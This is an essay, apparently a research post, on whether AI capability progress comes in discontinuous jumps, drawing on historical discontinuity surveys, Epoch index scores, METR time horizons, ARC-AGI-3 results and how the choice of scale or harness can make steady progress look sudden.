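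The survey partly supports Christiano's argument about chimpanzees and humans. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Measures close to a product's main purpose had two jumps across six trends. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother when people are trying to improve the thing they measure, although six trends is a small sample.

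Other cases fit Yudkowsky's account better. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were so fast that the first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. A similar jump could occur if AI became faster and cheaper at research for years before it could finish a project unaided. Grace points out that people who followed the separate trends could have foreseen some of these jumps. With missiles, they could have seen that any rocket able to cross the ocean would have to be far faster than a plane.

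### Testing o1-preview against the trend

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, is a natural candidate for a jump in AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130.0 in June 2024. Eighty-four days later o1-preview reached 135.9. AI Impacts' formula gives different answers for different baselines:

| Earlier trend | Expected gain in 84 days | Time ahead of trend |
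|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (all leading models since April 2024) | 3.5 | 2 months |
| 8 points a year (leading models before April 2024) | 1.8 | 6 months |
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 1.4 | 9 months |

The rate of 15 points a year comes partly from models that appeared after o1-preview, so nobody could have used it to forecast that model. The six-month figure is a better measure of how surprising o1-preview was in September 2024. The two-month figure shows that it was close to the faster trend that followed. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the assumed trend. The jump is about 400 years if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years if their growth was already accelerating towards infinity, as naval records suggest.

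The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, released on the same day, 136.6 points, with a 90 percent range of 133.0 to 138.0. At the bottom of that range, o1-mini would be slightly behind a trend of 15 points a year. At the top, it would be nine months ahead of a trend of 8 points a year.

None of these results comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires, but that threshold is hardly a fair test here. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 41 points, or just over five years at the old rate, so even if OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the day after GPT-4, the survey's method would not have counted it as even a moderate jump. Measuring jumps in years works for slow trends like the height of buildings, but it makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small.

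By this measure, the easy gains from teaching models to reason put o1-preview less than a year ahead. GPT-4 may have been a larger jump, because it led the index for about a year. But the earlier scores needed to measure that jump are the weakest part of the record. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

### The bend of 2024

The change in the index's slope, from about 8 points a year to about 15, mattered more than o1-preview's lead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. A slope can change without any jump, but the effects accumulate. The leading model would be about 7 points above the old trend after one year and about 17 points above it by September 2026, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

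Epoch AI tested this more carefully in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* by fitting several curves to part of the data and checking how well they predicted the rest. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. Across these three, two separate straight lines predicted better than the alternatives, which included a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The two lines don't have to meet, so a small jump where the trend changes is still possible. Epoch AI acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that its method of detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

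The measures may share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If developers began training models on the kinds of tasks that tests contain, all the scores could rise faster than general ability.

The cause of the bend is also unclear. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the reasoning model o1-preview appeared five months after the April 2024 bend. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March and finds several models without built-in reasoning on the faster trend. If the earlier dates are right, reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

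In Grace's survey, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a sign that further fast progress was likely. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

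### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR's time horizon has risen more dramatically than the index. According to the website Globaia, it went from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, which is nearly 15 doublings, or one about every six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction two months later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at that rate.

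METR can no longer tell whether the trend is continuing, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The reason lies in how it calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths, roughly

chance of success = 1/(1 + (L/H)^b)

L is the length of the task, H is the horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of 16-hour tasks and none of the test tasks are longer. Its horizon is 32 hours if b is 2 and 64 hours if b is 1. Results near 16 hours can't determine the horizon unless the slope is well known, and a few lucky successes could change the estimate greatly. A jump in the published horizon could therefore come from the curve-fitting, and a real jump in capability could go unnoticed.

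A better set of tasks would solve this problem, but the horizon would still largely measure reliability, and it can become infinite without the model having infinite ability. Suppose a model fails at 1 percent of the steps in a task, and this rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month. If a single failure ruins the task, the model's horizon grows about tenfold in nine months. After ten months it is infinite, because the model no longer makes mistakes. A pocket calculator already has an almost unlimited horizon for addition. Such a curve would look like an intelligence explosion, but it could result from steady improvement on tasks of ordinary difficulty.

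### One rise on three scales

The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like a jump. The Elo ratings used for chess are logarithmic, so that each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years would produce these results:

| Rating compared with the opponent | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
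| −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Although all three measures describe the same games, the expected score stays low for years, rises sharply and then levels off, while the rating and the odds do not. The rating is probably the best of the three for predicting how strong the next program will be, but a grandmaster who cares about losing will notice the sudden rise in the score.

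ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, produced one of the steepest rises of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent when it introduced it in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. If these scores are treated as simple success rates, the odds of success rose about threefold a month up to July and 2.7-fold a month after that. Progress on this scale was fast but nearly steady, although the raw scores look like a sudden breakthrough. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the starting score is so low that a small error in it would change the first rate a lot.

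A larger jump came the same day from changing only the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. This multiplied the odds of success by about 600, while the whole rise since March had multiplied them by about 330. The first harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because all of them can use it, but the second better shows what Astra can do with software designed for it. Putting the 99.9 percent next to the earlier scores on a graph would make a gain from the harness look like a gain from the model. Other models might also have gained from their own harnesses, so the result does not show how far ahead Astra was.

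### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Some apparent jumps come only from the timing of releases. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, by about 17 points. Steady progress of 15 points a year would have produced a lead of about 16.

To find out whether progress inside a company is smooth, someone has to test models before their release. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR published an independent assessment of how much AI research at Anthropic had accelerated by October, and estimated that progress had about doubled. This estimate is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The public record therefore lagged behind the models the company already had.

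This estimate is the best candidate so far for an acceleration caused by AI's contribution. The earlier changes have more ordinary explanations. Reasoning models learn from their own attempts at problems, which is a limited kind of self-improvement, but people devised the method and decided how much computation it would use. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from software around the model, and the scores do not show how much of the work AI did. Even at Anthropic, extra computation or staff could account for some of the doubling. The benchmark trend in the assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

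Public data on released models could reveal a second bend in the trend, but Epoch AI finds that the leading score has so far risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If the leading models started to gain 30 points a year, they would be about five points above the present trend after four months. That gap is as wide as the full uncertainty range for o1-mini, so the change should be visible across several releases, unless the company responsible did not release its new models.
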